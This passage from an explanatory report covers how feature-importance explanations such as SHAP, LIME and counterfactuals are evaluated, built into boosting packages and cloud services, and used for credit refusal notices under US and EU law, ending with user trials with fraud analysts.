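AIX360 has two metrics for evaluating explanations, faithfulness and monotonicity. As Bodria and colleagues explain, faithfulness measures whether removing the features with high scores affects the model most. Monotonicity measures whether the model's performance keeps rising as features are added in order of increasing importance. Both metrics need a score for each feature, so neither can be used to evaluate a ProtoDash prototype or a Boolean rule.

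A common version of faithfulness is the correlation between the scores and the change in output when each feature is removed. Like SHAP, the metric has to fill in a value for the removed feature. For the refused applicant's score of 40, it could use the average of past applicants or the opposite value. A counterfactual has no scores, but one could enter "low debt" as −30 for debt and 0 for the other two features:

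| Explanation | Removed feature set to its average | Removed feature set to its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Counterfactual: low debt | 0.03 | 0.69 |

SHAP and LIME each get a perfect faithfulness score when the metric removes features the same way the method does. The counterfactual scores lowest in both columns, so a developer who picks the explanation with the highest faithfulness would never choose it, even though it is the only one of the three that directly describes how to get the loan.

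Software for evaluating explanations mostly covers feature importance and heatmaps, which are importance scores drawn on an image. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a 2023 paper by Le, Nauta and colleagues, reviewed 17 toolkits, of which 12 only evaluate explanations and five, including AIX360 and Captum, also produce them. Thirteen of the 17 supported only feature importance, heatmaps or both. The scheme used in the review has 13 types of explanation, but the toolkits covered only five, and counterfactuals were not among them. Of the 86 metrics the review counted, 52 applied to heatmaps and 51 to feature importance, but only two each to prototypes, decision trees and rules.

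The review excluded toolkits without a metric, so it doesn't cover DiCE, Alibi or InterpretML. The share among all explanation software may therefore be quite different from the 13 of 17 found among software that evaluates explanations. The figures also come from searches in late 2022. Two packages from 2025 show that the emphasis on feature importance persists but is no longer universal. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) covers only importance methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Afful's ExplainBench includes DiCE alongside LIME and SHAP and compares them on fidelity, sparsity and stability.

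Metrics with the same name can also give very different results. Le and colleagues tested one called infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the change in the model's output when the input changes:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

*I* is a random change to the input, and Φ is the list of scores. Lower values are better. They explained a neural network's prediction for one image of a handwritten digit with three methods, and calculated infidelity with the original code and three toolkits, all on default settings:

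| Software | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

GradientShap is a variant of SHAP for neural networks, and saliency uses the plain gradient. All four programs rank the methods in the same order, but saliency is 216 times as bad as integrated gradients in Quantus and only 1.3 times as bad in Captum. Le and colleagues attribute this to the different random changes that the toolkits make by default. The test used only one image, but that is enough to show that values from different toolkits cannot be compared.

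Sometimes even the definitions differ. In *xai_evals*, monotonicity is the share of neighbouring features whose scores have the same sign. The refused applicant's scores are negative for income and debt and positive for tenure, so with the columns in that order the result is 0.5. If the lender moves the tenure column to the middle, the result drops to 0, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Faithfulness in the same package multiplies the size of each score by the change in output and averages the products, so doubling all of a method's scores would double its result. Le and colleagues advise researchers to use several metrics and to publish the toolkit's version and settings with every result.

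## SHAP in gradient-boosting packages and cloud platforms

Many people get SHAP values without installing an explanation library. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used packages for training boosted trees, can compute the values themselves. The explanation services on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms all use Shapley values. Some products compute SHAP values automatically. According to DataRobot's *SHAP Prediction Explanations*, the company's modelling platform does this and initially shows the five most important features for each record.

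### Built-in contributions

XGBoost's ordinary prediction function can also return SHAP values. According to XGBoost's *Prediction*, the `pred_contribs` option returns a row for each record, with one number per feature and one extra. If a boosted model reproduced the loan score exactly, the refused applicant's row would be −16, −6, +5 and 57. The last number is the average score, and the four add up to the applicant's score of 40. LightGBM uses the same layout and takes its average over the training data.

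| | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | `pred_contribs` | `predict_contrib` | `ShapValues` |
| On by default | no | no | no |
| Interactions between features | for each record | for each record, through the separate SHAP package | one strength score per pair |
| Limits | approximate version runs only on ordinary processors, not on GPUs | not available for linear trees, which fit a line in each leaf | needs a dataset as well as the model |

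Two of the option names refer only to contributions, so a user can get SHAP values without having heard of SHAP or of any other way to define a contribution.

XGBoost can also separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. For the version of the loan model with a 20-point bonus for high income and low debt, the refused applicant's interaction values are:

| | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
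| Income | −19.2 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Debt | +1.6 | −9.2 | 0 |
| Tenure | 0 | 0 | +5.0 |

Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary SHAP value, such as −17.6 for income. The two +1.6 entries correct for counting the lost bonus twice, once under income and once under debt. A standard bar chart shows only the row totals, so readers can't tell that income and debt interact.

By default, CatBoost's *get_feature_importance* returns one score per feature for the whole model. The score is based on changes in the predictions for most models and on changes in the loss for ranking models. To explain the prediction for a single applicant, a user has to request SHAP values or a comparison between two records.

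CatBoost's *ShapValues* page defines the value function as the model's expected output conditional on the known features, which doesn't quite match what the software calculates. The page also describes the method as an implementation of TreeSHAP, which follows the branches of the trees. In the earlier example, where the model uses only income but tenure is an exact copy of it in the data, true conditional values would be −8 for each feature. TreeSHAP gives −16 to income and 0 to tenure because the model never splits on tenure. A user who relies on the formula to find proxies for a protected characteristic could therefore miss one.

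CatBoost users can also supply reference data, and the software then computes "Independent Tree SHAP values". This version fills in unknown features from the reference records, regardless of the known features' values. Supplying this optional argument therefore changes what the SHAP values measure but leaves the output format the same.

### Amazon SageMaker Clarify

SageMaker Clarify, the explanation service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses KernelSHAP, which works with any kind of model. AWS's *Model Explainability* says the same method covers tables, text and images. Clarify also draws partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when every record gets the same value for one feature. In the loan model, the average score is 41 if everyone has a low income and 61 if everyone has a high one.

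SageMaker customers can get these explanations without setting them up. Autopilot, SageMaker's tool for building models automatically, uses Clarify's tools and SHAP to explain its models, according to AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot*.

AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* presents the method as a way to handle dependence between features. Dropping one of two highly correlated features may change nothing, so the calculation considers every combination of features. This helps when a model can get the same information from either of two columns. The calculation can still create impossible records, because Clarify replaces unknown values with those of a baseline record, whether or not they fit the known ones.

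AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* calls the choice of baseline "crucial" and warns that different baselines give different explanations. If the user doesn't choose one, SageMaker Clarify finds one by clustering the input data, so the user gets a chart without having decided what each case is being compared with.

One of the baselines AWS suggests is an average record. This works well for the loan score, giving the same −16, −6 and +5 as before. For the decision to approve or refuse, however, all three features get exactly zero. The average record scores 57, which is a refusal, and swapping in the applicant's values never raises the score above 62, so every combination is also a refusal. AWS also suggests baselines chosen for a purpose, such as applicants from a similar demographic background. A lender could use approved applicants as the baseline, and the chart would then show nonzero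 values.

Other settings affect the results too. Clarify can combine the values for individual records into a global score in several ways, which AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists. For the loan score they give:

| Setting | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| Mean squared value | 64 | 144 | 25 |
| Median | +4 | −6 | 0 |

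Tenure moves every applicant's score by five points, but the median makes it look irrelevant because half the applicants gain and half lose. A lender might want to change two defaults described on the same AWS page. Clarify doesn't save the SHAP values for individual records, so the lender might later have nothing to show a refused applicant. It also doesn't convert the model's output to log odds.

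XGBoost's built-in values for a yes-or-no model, by contrast, are in log odds. A contribution of +0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 50% to 67% but a probability of 95% only to about 97%. Charts for the same model can therefore look quite different in XGBoost and in Clarify.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends the open-source SHAP package for explanations, calling it "the same engine Clarify uses". It also recommends SHAP for rebuilding Clarify's checks on whether a deployed model's feature scores drift over time.

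Results may not match after a lender switches software. For bias measures, AWS refers customers to the exact formulas so that their code reproduces Clarify's output. It makes no such promise for SHAP values, which depend on the baseline and the sampling. The lender needs its old baseline as well as its old explanations to tell a change in the model from a change in the software.

### Google Vertex AI

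Google's Vertex Explainable AI has three methods for scoring features: sampled Shapley, integrated gradients and XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of an image. Google Cloud's *Improve explanations for AutoML image classification* describes all three as variants of Shapley values.

Sampled Shapley draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. In the loan model with the bonus, the strongest applicant scores 110 and the refused applicant 40. Income accounts for either 40 or 20 points of that 70-point gap, depending on the order. With ten random orders, the estimate of the 30-point average is typically off by about 3 points, and using forty would halve that error. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* recommends more orders, which it calls paths, for more precision. Google Cloud requires users who train models with their own code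 to configure the explanations themselves.

The limitations page also warns that feature scores alone can't show whether a model is fair or sound. But its claim that an attribution shows whether the model uses a feature is too strong, because in Létoffé and colleagues' small tree, the feature that determines the output has a Shapley value of zero.

Vertex also offers explanations by example. According to SoftwareOne, a software marketplace, it can search the training data for cases similar to the one being explained. Google is now moving Vertex AI into Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, so instructions written for Vertex may soon be out of date.

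### Azure Machine Learning

According to Microsoft, its Responsible AI dashboard explains a model by training a surrogate with LightGBM to imitate it, then applying TreeSHAP to the surrogate. This makes TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, usable on any model, but the SHAP values are exact for the surrogate, not for the model that makes the decisions.

If the surrogate for the loan decision learned only to approve everyone with low debt, it would agree with the lender on 98% of applicants. For the refused applicant, it would give −0.20 to debt and nothing to income or tenure, whereas the values for the lender's own tree are −0.177, −0.027 and +0.023. The lender refuses the other 2%, who have low debt, a low income and short tenure, but the surrogate would approve them, so their charts would explain approvals that never happened. LightGBM would probably learn such a small model's rule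 correctly. With a complicated model, the user should check how often the surrogate disagrees with it, and especially whether the two agree on the case being explained.

Surrogates are also central to Azure's Python package for explanations. Its key class wraps them, according to Microsoft's *interpret Package*, and it also supports SHAP explainers. Azure's dashboard offers more variety than Clarify. Microsoft lists counterfactual analysis, error analysis and causal inference alongside feature importance. A lender could therefore use the dashboard to look for a change that would reverse a loan refusal.

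AWS has given a date and terms for its service. The descriptions of the Google and Microsoft services explain what they do but don't commit the companies to maintaining them, so anyone starting a project in late 2026 should first confirm with the provider that the service will continue.

### How widely people use SHAP

According to researchers quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, more than 34,000 publications had cited the 2017 SHAP paper by May 2025. The LIME paper, published a year earlier, had 21,343 citations in January 2025. The two counts may come from different databases, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

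Citations measure attention from researchers. They are evidence of how common a method is, but they don't show how accurate it is or, in SHAP's case, how many lenders use it. They also include papers that attack SHAP, such as Létoffé and colleagues' own. The passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote also credits SHAP with contributing to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and they rightly reply that popularity cannot establish rigour.

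Counting package downloads would both overcount and undercount SHAP's users. An automated test that reinstalls the package every night adds a download each time, as does other software that installs it as a dependency. But people who use XGBoost's built-in SHAP option or run Clarify on Amazon's computers don't download the package at all.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call Shapley values the "de facto standard" for tabular data. Most of these researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, so they know what such companies use. Their claim is still a judgement rather than a count.

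SHAP and LIME each appear in six of the nine libraries compared in the previous section. However, the products above include Shapley values but not LIME among their main methods for tabular data. SHAP's advantage may therefore come less from explanation libraries than from the software in which people train and run their models.

### Why SHAP became the default

People have proposed many reasons for SHAP's dominance. Some explain why software scores features instead of showing counterfactuals or examples, and others explain why it uses SHAP instead of LIME to score them.

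| Proposed reason | Also true of LIME? | Also true of counterfactual search? | Evidence that it led people to SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can explain any model | yes | yes, for some methods | one company's stated reason |
| It is fast for trees | no | not in general | good, though indirect |
| A uniqueness theorem supports it | no | no | some |
| A result always comes back | yes | no | inference |
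| The output is a bar chart | yes | no | inference |
| It needs no feasibility rules or stored cases | mostly | no | inference |
| Tutorials and reviewers expect it | partly | less so | documented for tutorials, inference for reviewers |

Speed is the best-supported explanation for SHAP's lead over LIME. By CatBoost's formula, the work of explaining one applicant is proportional, for each tree, to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. A tree six questions deep has 64 leaves, so it takes about 2,300 steps, and a thousand such trees take 2.3 million. KernelSHAP with 2,000 groups of features and 100 background records sends 200,000 records through the same trees, which takes 1.2 billion questions. The steps aren't all the same size, but a gap of around 500 times is large enough to allow for that.

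XGBoost's developers have kept working on speed. The package now calculates exact SHAP values on CPUs and GPUs with an algorithm that Wettenstein and colleagues published in 2026. Three competing packages probably would not all have built in SHAP unless their users wanted it, but this doesn't prove that users cared most about speed.

Speed also affects which version of SHAP people use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal Shapley values out of their comparison because these require extra models or assumptions that often don't suit systems that must answer within milliseconds. Even KernelSHAP was too slow for that setting, so they trained a separate model to predict the Shapley values in a single step.

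In a blog post about Autopilot, AWS says it used KernelSHAP because the method can explain any model and can therefore handle Autopilot's complex feature processing. LIME and permutation importance can also explain any model, so this reason doesn't by itself explain why AWS chose SHAP over them. Nor does it explain why the boosting packages adopted SHAP, since their built-in method works only on trees.

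The same post says that SHAP became popular "probably due to its strong theoretical basis", which is a guess. AWS's documentation does repeat the uniqueness result to customers, and Krishna and colleagues' survey of 25 people provides some evidence from users. Respondents mostly chose KernelSHAP when explanations conflicted, and often gave a method's theory or publication date as a reason. If the uniqueness theorem does reassure people, they are reading more into it than it proves, because it leaves the choice of baseline open.

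A SHAP calculation returns a result for every applicant, while a counterfactual search can find nothing, as happens for the refused applicant if the debt cannot change. Developers of commercial software have an obvious reason to prefer a method that always returns a result, though no developer quoted above gives that reason. Such a method can still return a useless result, as with Clarify's three zeros.

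Bar charts are common. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues modelled their screen for fraud analysts on professional risk tools, and it shows a risk score, a bar chart of Shapley values and short phrases derived from those values. A bar chart can also fit any number of features into a fixed space. DataRobot does this by adding the smaller values together under "Sum of all other features", where contributions of +8 and −8 cancel to zero. This helps explain why products score features, but not why they would use SHAP rather than LIME, whose output fits the same chart.

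KernelSHAP needs background data or a baseline, which somebody has to supply. The built-in tree version needs neither, because the trees already record how many training examples went down each branch. The SHAP project's tutorial *Census income classification with XGBoost* presents this as an advantage. A developer with only the saved model can compute SHAP values in one line of code, but to produce a useful counterfactual, they also need to know what the applicant can change. SHAP therefore takes less effort, though it is only an inference that this decided the choice for many developers.

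The last reason is habit. CatBoost's documentation refers users to the SHAP package for plotting SHAP values, LightGBM's refers them to it for interactions, and AWS now refers Clarify users to it for feature scores, so a newcomer who follows the official instructions will learn SHAP first. Reviewers of scientific papers may well ask for SHAP plots because they have seen so many, but confirming this would take a study of actual reviews. If so, some of the 34,000 citations are a result of SHAP being the default as well as a sign of it.

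## Credit refusals and the law on giving reasons

Lenders in the United States must give reasons when they refuse an applicant, and applicants in the European Union can often demand an explanation. Neither legal system prescribes a method. LIME and SHAP do not appear in the American rules on stating reasons, in the relevant articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, or in the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on credit scoring. Lenders therefore have to work out for themselves whether their software's output counts as a reason.

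A notice based on SHAP values for the refused applicant's score of 40 names income first and debt second. One based on a counterfactual names only debt, because low debt alone would have been enough to get the loan.

### Principal reasons and reason codes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires this statement to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

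The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of the rule. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
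- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without saying that it was too short.

The refused applicant could therefore receive a letter that contains only the words "income" and "debt" as reasons, with no amounts and no cut-off.

Lenders usually keep a fixed list of such phrases, called reason codes, and let software choose among them. Importance scores can be turned into reason codes in four steps:

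1. Calculate a score for each feature of the refused application.
2. Discard the features that counted in the applicant's favour.
3. Combine features that measure much the same thing, and rank the results by size.
4. Print the standard phrase for the first few, usually no more than four.

The last step can introduce a mistake even when the scores are right. If the code for income reads "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", the notice describes a comparison that is not part of the loan model, because the amount requested is not one of the model's features.

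### Two averages, two main reasons

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In the loan example, the lowest passing score is 70, and everyone who gets it has low income, low debt and long tenure:

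| | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant's points | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| **Shortfall against all applicants** | **16** | **6** | **none** |
| Average of applicants who scored 70 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| **Shortfall against those applicants** | **none** | **30** | **none** |

The first comparison produces the same numbers as SHAP with all past applicants as background data, and the second produces the counterfactual notice. Regulation B accepts both, along with any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. Both notices therefore meet its wording for this applicant, even though they give different main reasons. The two methods give different first reasons for 22% of the refused applicants in the loan example.

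Both methods assume a scorecard, in which each factor has its own points. A boosted model has no such points, but SHAP values are an obvious substitute because they divide the whole score among the features. This may be another reason lenders use SHAP, though it is only an inference from the rule's wording.

A SHAP notice is safer if it lists both income and high debt as reasons. When a lender automatically refuses someone because of a single negative factor, such as a bankruptcy, the CFPB requires the lender to disclose that factor. High debt has the same effect in the loan model, since nobody with high debt can reach 65, but it is debatable whether this counts as an automatic refusal when nobody wrote it down as a rule. A notice that gave only the top SHAP reason would list income and omit high debt, even though high debt guaranteed the refusal.

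The type of SHAP value also matters, because the reasons for a refusal must relate only to factors the system scored. Conditional SHAP values, unlike marginal ones, can attribute part of a decision to a feature the model ignores. A lender that used conditional values could therefore break the rule even if its software had no errors.

Counterfactual notices are harder to defend when there are several ways to get the loan. An applicant with low income, low debt and short tenure scores 60, and either a high income or a long tenure would be enough for approval. A notice that named only tenure would be correct as advice, but it would arguably leave out a principal reason, because income is the applicant's largest shortfall against the average of all applicants. A search limited to changes the applicant can make may also find none that would lead to approval, and the lender would still have to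 give reasons.

### What the regulator said, and withdrew

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses, and that not understanding its own model is no defence for a lender. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons.

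A footnote to the circular covered post hoc explanations without naming any method. It called them approximations of the model and said that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. This clearly applies to LIME, and to SHAP values computed from a surrogate, as in Microsoft's dashboard. It is less clear what validation would mean for exact SHAP values. A lender can confirm that −16 is the correct value for income, but that doesn't show that income was the main reason for the refusal.

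The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against giving vague reasons, and against ticking the closest item on the checklist in Regulation B's sample notices if it was not the real reason. If a model refused someone credit because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

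The 2023 circular also quoted a related duty in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies when a lender relies on a credit score from a consumer report. The lender must disclose the key factors that lowered the score, "in the order of their importance based on their effect on the credit score". Even if the applicant's 40 were such a score, this rule would not determine whether to list income or debt first, because SHAP and LIME measure effects differently and rank the two in opposite orders.

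Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's policy was to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal therefore doesn't imply that the circulars misread the law.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. The circulars did not create this duty, and the CFPB had described them as statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026, but the three main changes in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not refusal notices. A copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002* checked on August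 24, 2026 still contains the sample notices. There is no longer an official statement that lenders must validate post hoc explanations, but their reasons must still be accurate, which is hard to ensure without some validation.

When Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Refused applicants would see the recorded values for income, debt and tenure, which neither notice provides. An applicant whose record still listed a debt they had paid off could then have it corrected. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

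### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

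These rules can also cover a company that only sells scores. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

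An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation must allow the person to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex.

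The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the definition of a counterfactual, although the judgment does not use the word. The Court presents it as one possibility for the national court to consider, so companies are not obliged to use counterfactuals.

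A notice based on SHAP values fits this example poorly because it lists income first without showing that the lender would have refused the loan even if income had been high. LIME's coefficients fit better because they describe how the score changes when each feature changes.

The counterfactual notice fits the example well but may not be enough, because it names only debt and the applicant must also be able to understand that the lender used income and tenure. A better explanation under the GDPR might read: "We gave you points for your income, your debt and the time in your job. You needed 65 points and had 40. With low debt you would have had 70 and received the loan. With a high income but the same debt, you would have had 60 and we would still have refused." The lender can write this from the results of the three queries, without explanation software.

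The loan formula itself might also be acceptable, because the Court objected to *complex* formulas and most applicants could probably follow three additions. Simple models have this advantage, and no post hoc method can give it to a complex one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI systems, explains that the company using the system, such as the lender, must provide the explanation, rather than the developer. The right applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

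Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would also help an applicant if a loan officer reviewed their file after seeing the model's score.

Its wording refers to the decision rather than the score, so a lender that uses SHAP could follow it more closely by charting the reasons for the approval or refusal. That chart puts debt first. Neither the chart nor a counterfactual describes the role of the AI system, so the lender would have to add, for example, that an employee made the final decision and almost always followed the score.

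The right's start date is harder to determine. An annotated copy of *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026, as in the original act. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for systems such as those used in credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it, and it has formally applied since August 2, 2026.

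However, the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply. An applicant refused a loan today by a fully automated decision would have a stronger case under the GDPR, and relying on Article 86 before December 2027 would be risky.

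### Which notice helps the applicant

The counterfactual notice is more useful to the refused applicant. Someone who reads "income, debt" may well start with income, find a better-paid job, reapply with a score of 60 and be refused again. Someone who reads the counterfactual notice would deal with the debt and get the loan, provided the lender had not changed its model or cut-off.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) object to both kinds of notice in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Each kind highlights a few features and withholds the others, which they argue is useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

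They point out that both methods need a way to make different features comparable, and that using the distribution of the training data may be a poor way to do it. In the loan example, if only 20% of past applicants had a high income, instead of 80%, the average for income would be 4 points. Debt, with its shortfall of 6, would then be the main reason in the SHAP notice, although neither the formula nor the applicant's file had changed.

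Another assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Listing "debt" as a reason does not tell the applicant how much to repay or which debts the lender counts. The notices are also written as if the features mattered only for this decision, but an applicant who sells a car to pay off a loan may no longer be able to get to work.

The remaining assumptions concern the model, which Barocas and colleagues say must be stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. *Monotonic* means that increasing a feature always pushes the result in the same direction. If the model isn't monotonic, a notice that lists only "length of residence", as Regulation B permits, could lead the reader to change the feature in the wrong direction. The limit to two outcomes is unrealistic for many loans because lenders also set the interest rate. An applicant might be approved because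 of low debt but need a high income to get a lower rate.

Barocas and colleagues also worry that this leaves the lender with the power to decide which features to mention. For example, a lender can compare the applicant with whichever of Regulation B's two averages produces the more convenient reason. But a lender that wanted to choose the most helpful reason would have to know a lot about the applicant's life, and collecting that information would intrude on the autonomy that the explanation was supposed to respect.

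More complete explanations would reduce the lender's discretion but reveal more of the model. The suggested GDPR letter already discloses the points for income and debt, and one more sentence about tenure would disclose the entire formula. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secret protection meant it did not have to provide more. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company in this position must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's right to know. EU countries cannot decide the outcome in advance, so Austria's rule that trade secrets normally prevail was incompatible with the GDPR.

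## Trials with fraud analysts and loan decisions

The law on credit refusals is based on the assumption that reasons help the refused applicant. Companies also show explanations to their own staff, such as analysts reviewing suspicious payments or loan officers reviewing applications. Researchers seldom run trials to measure whether explanations help these people make better decisions. Röber and colleagues cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method tested it with users.

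### The same task with and without a model

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter with three professional fraud analysts. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the trees of a random forest and credits each question with the change it makes to the average prediction. The analysts decided whether real online purchases were fraudulent, with the help of a model that a large online retailer already used. They worked with three levels of information:

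1. the transaction data only
2. the data and the model's score
3. the data, the score and an explanation

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate. All three explanation methods recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the analysts were still less accurate than with the data alone. The model may have been of little use here because analysts only review purchases that it could not classify with confidence.

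Without the data-only stage, the explanations would have appeared to help. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that an earlier trial by Lundberg and colleagues never tested the model's output without SHAP values. Five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations, and did better with both the output and the SHAP values than with neither. The improvement could therefore have come entirely from the model.

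The analysts in the 2021 trial also rated the explanations after each case. They liked LIME least, and Jesus and colleagues suspect this was because its explanations changed so little from one case to the next.

### Fifteen per cent fraud instead of fifty

Half of the purchases in the 2021 trial were fraudulent, because Jesus and colleagues had balanced the sample. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but used new transactions and the true fraud rate of 15%.

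The right decision on the same evidence can depend on the rate of fraud. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of fraudulent purchases and 20% of legitimate ones. In a balanced sample, 75% of the purchases with the sign are fraudulent, so the analyst should reject them. If only 15% of all purchases are fraudulent, 35% of those with the sign are, and rejecting them is usually a mistake. An explanation that draws attention to the sign could therefore raise accuracy in the balanced sample and lower it at work.

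The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves the 82.1% of purchases that score below 500 and rejects the 3.2% that score above 617. The analysts mainly see the cases in between. In the new trial, as in their normal work, they could approve a purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They could not escalate purchases in the 2021 trial.

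Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, which they call percent dollar regret:

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, rejected}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i\;+\sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the value of purchase *i*, and α is the cost of an approved fraud as a multiple of that value. β is the probability that a wrongly rejected customer abandons the purchase. λ is the value of the customer's future purchases as a multiple of the current one, and δ is the probability of losing them.

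For example, if legitimate purchases total $10,000, α is 2, β is 0.5 and λ is zero, rejecting a legitimate $100 order adds 0.5 percentage points to the regret. Approving a fraudulent $1,000 order adds 20, though accuracy would count each as one error.

The trial had seven conditions with 500 decisions in each: the data alone, the data with the score, the three explanation methods, and two sham conditions with random or irrelevant explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that adding real explanations to the score improved the analysts' decisions. They changed the fraud rate, the measure of success and the available decisions together, so the trial does not show which change made the earlier benefit disappear. Both trials also used the same small group of analysts, and others might use explanations differently.

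### Eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a wider range of people and data. Their 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets, which covered maternal health, German credit, home equity credit, personal incomes and card fraud. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts. Most of the others knew something about machine learning, and 25 of the 37 had used Shapley values before. But for four of the data sets, at most about 13% of participants said they knew the subject.

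The screen showed the model's score and the four features with the largest Shapley values, and participants could also look through the data. They marked each case as "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The eight versions of SHAP differed only in how they filled in unknown features. Each participant saw different versions in random order, without knowing which was which, and some cases with no explanation.

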